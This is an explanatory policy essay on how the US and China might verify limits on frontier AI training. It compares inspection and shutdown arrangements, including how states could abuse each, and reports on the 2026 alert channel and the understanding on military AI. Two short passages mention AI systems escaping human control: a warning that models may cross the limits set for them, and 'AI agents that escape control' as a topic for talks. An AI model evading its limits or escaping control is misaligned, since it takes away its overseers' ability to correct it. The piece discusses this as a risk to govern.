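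A state that is behind can have competitive reasons to object to a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, has called for slower frontier development but also for blocking chip sales to China. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to judge such a proposal by its competitive effects as well as its safety benefits. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

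Even a permanent lead in AI isn't worth much if the leader can't control the systems it builds. At the same forum, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. A government that took the possibility of losing control seriously could want limits on its rival even while it was ahead, and it would probably have to accept monitoring of its own laboratories in return.

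### Options for protecting the monitoring

States that did agree to monitoring could protect it in several ways, each of which creates its own opportunity for abuse.

| Arrangement | Who must agree | How a state could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal access | Both governments, and the site owners unless the law compels them | Send spies as inspectors, or suspend visits to gain leverage |
| Jointly run equipment | Both governments, site operators and equipment suppliers | Withhold approval for repairs, or hide a transmitter in a device |
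| Neutral inspectorate | All member states, which also pay for it | Place intelligence officers on its staff, or withhold money |
| Consultative commission | Both governments | Keep talking while a banned run continues |
| Treating interference as a violation | The parties, and whoever judges the evidence | Stage an incident and blame the other side |
| Graduated penalties | The parties, and states whose trade the penalties affect | Use a small fault as a pretext for sanctions |
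| Powering chips down when monitoring stops | Both governments and data center operators | Jam a rival's monitors to shut its chips down |

Reciprocal access is probably the simplest arrangement to negotiate, but equal rights can impose unequal burdens. Ten visits a year would cover every data center in a country with ten, but only a fifth of those in a country with 50. Reciprocity can also lead one side to stop cooperating when the other does. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States stopped sending notifications about its own missiles and revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

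If the two sides ran monitoring equipment jointly, they would argue less about whose readings were right, but either could block the project. In 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a center in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share data on missile launches. It never opened, partly because of disagreements over taxes and liability.

An inspectorate that is meant to be neutral is useful only if it is neutral in practice. Governments lent UNSCOM much of its staff. The commission that replaced it in 1999 sensibly responded to the spying scandal by making its inspectors UN employees. An AI inspectorate would need the same rule, and would also have to check its own equipment for hidden devices.

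A global inspectorate has little political support in Washington. At the November Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Xi, by contrast, has urged the UN to take a leading role, The Free Press Journal reports. A smaller group led by either power would not look neutral to the other. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November, a Chinese spokeswoman objected to closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA (2026).

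The commission under the ABM Treaty held regular private talks, which helped more in some disputes than in others. In the 1970s Soviet officials complained about shelters the United States had put over missile silos during construction. The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather, but eventually made them smaller. The commission was less useful after 1983, when American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow one. Soviet officials insisted it was for tracking spacecraft and didn't admit the violation until 1989. An AI commission would need a deadline after which talks could no longer delay an inspection.

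If interfering with monitoring were a violation, the verifier would not have to prove that anyone had used a monitoring blackout for a banned run, but it would still have to prove who caused the blackout. A rule that is easier to enforce would make the host responsible for keeping the monitoring equipment inside its data centers working, whatever the cause of a failure. The verifier could then reserve accusations of sabotage for cases with good evidence.

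Penalties deter best when the violator can't veto them. Daley suggests escalating penalties, which could include extra inspections and the suspension of access to each other's markets. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a party complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Russia and China couldn't veto the return of sanctions, but they refused to recognize it, and the procedure couldn't make them enforce the sanctions.

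Powering down unmonitored chips by a fixed deadline is the only arrangement on the list that could act as fast as a training run. However, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the example site would lose $480,000 a day, and its users would lose service. Spare sensors, and a right to compensation from any state found to have caused the monitoring outage, would give states less reason to disrupt monitoring to force a shutdown. An operator could also refuse to comply, unless the chips had a built-in shutdown mechanism that both sides trusted.

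A commission and a shutdown rule are more useful together, because the shutdown keeps a cheater from gaining anything while the commission finds out what went wrong. Alone, a commission is too slow and a shutdown rule is too easy for a rival to exploit. Only two governments would need to agree to this combination at the start, although other countries that host large numbers of chips would have to join later.

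### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials have so far discussed warnings and risks, but not inspections. In talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

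Less than a week later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced their AI dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes their statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council uses "AI".

War on the Rocks classifies these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary measures meant to reduce the risk of misunderstandings. They include no verification or enforcement. The sender of an alert chooses what to report, and the receiver has no right to check it. A state could send honest warnings about accidents and say nothing about a secret training run.

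Voluntary measures can make later verification easier. In 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, which they used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to create permanent centers for reducing nuclear risks, and these centers later carried the notifications that arms control treaties required. But voluntary measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness.

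The AI channel wasn't yet working in mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Until then, the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said that talks around the APEC summit would cover how the two sides could warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

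Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

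The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024, by contrast, the two governments had publicly affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with their new understanding on military AI or which operations it covers, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding would be even harder to verify than a limit on training, because an inspector would have to know whether an officer had really considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it, which counting chips wouldn't reveal.

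The two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News, 2026), but it is unclear whether it took place. In early December, The Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen.

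Experts have gone further than their governments. On November 24, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the possibilities and limits of cooperation on verification. Zhao expects officials to start with narrower subjects, such as incident reports, AI agents that escape control, and misuse by hackers and other non-state groups. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said at the Hong Kong forum that the two countries should first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

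Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Lianhe Zaobao (2026). Chip location checks could help verify an AI agreement, but Beijing is first encountering them as a proposed American export control.
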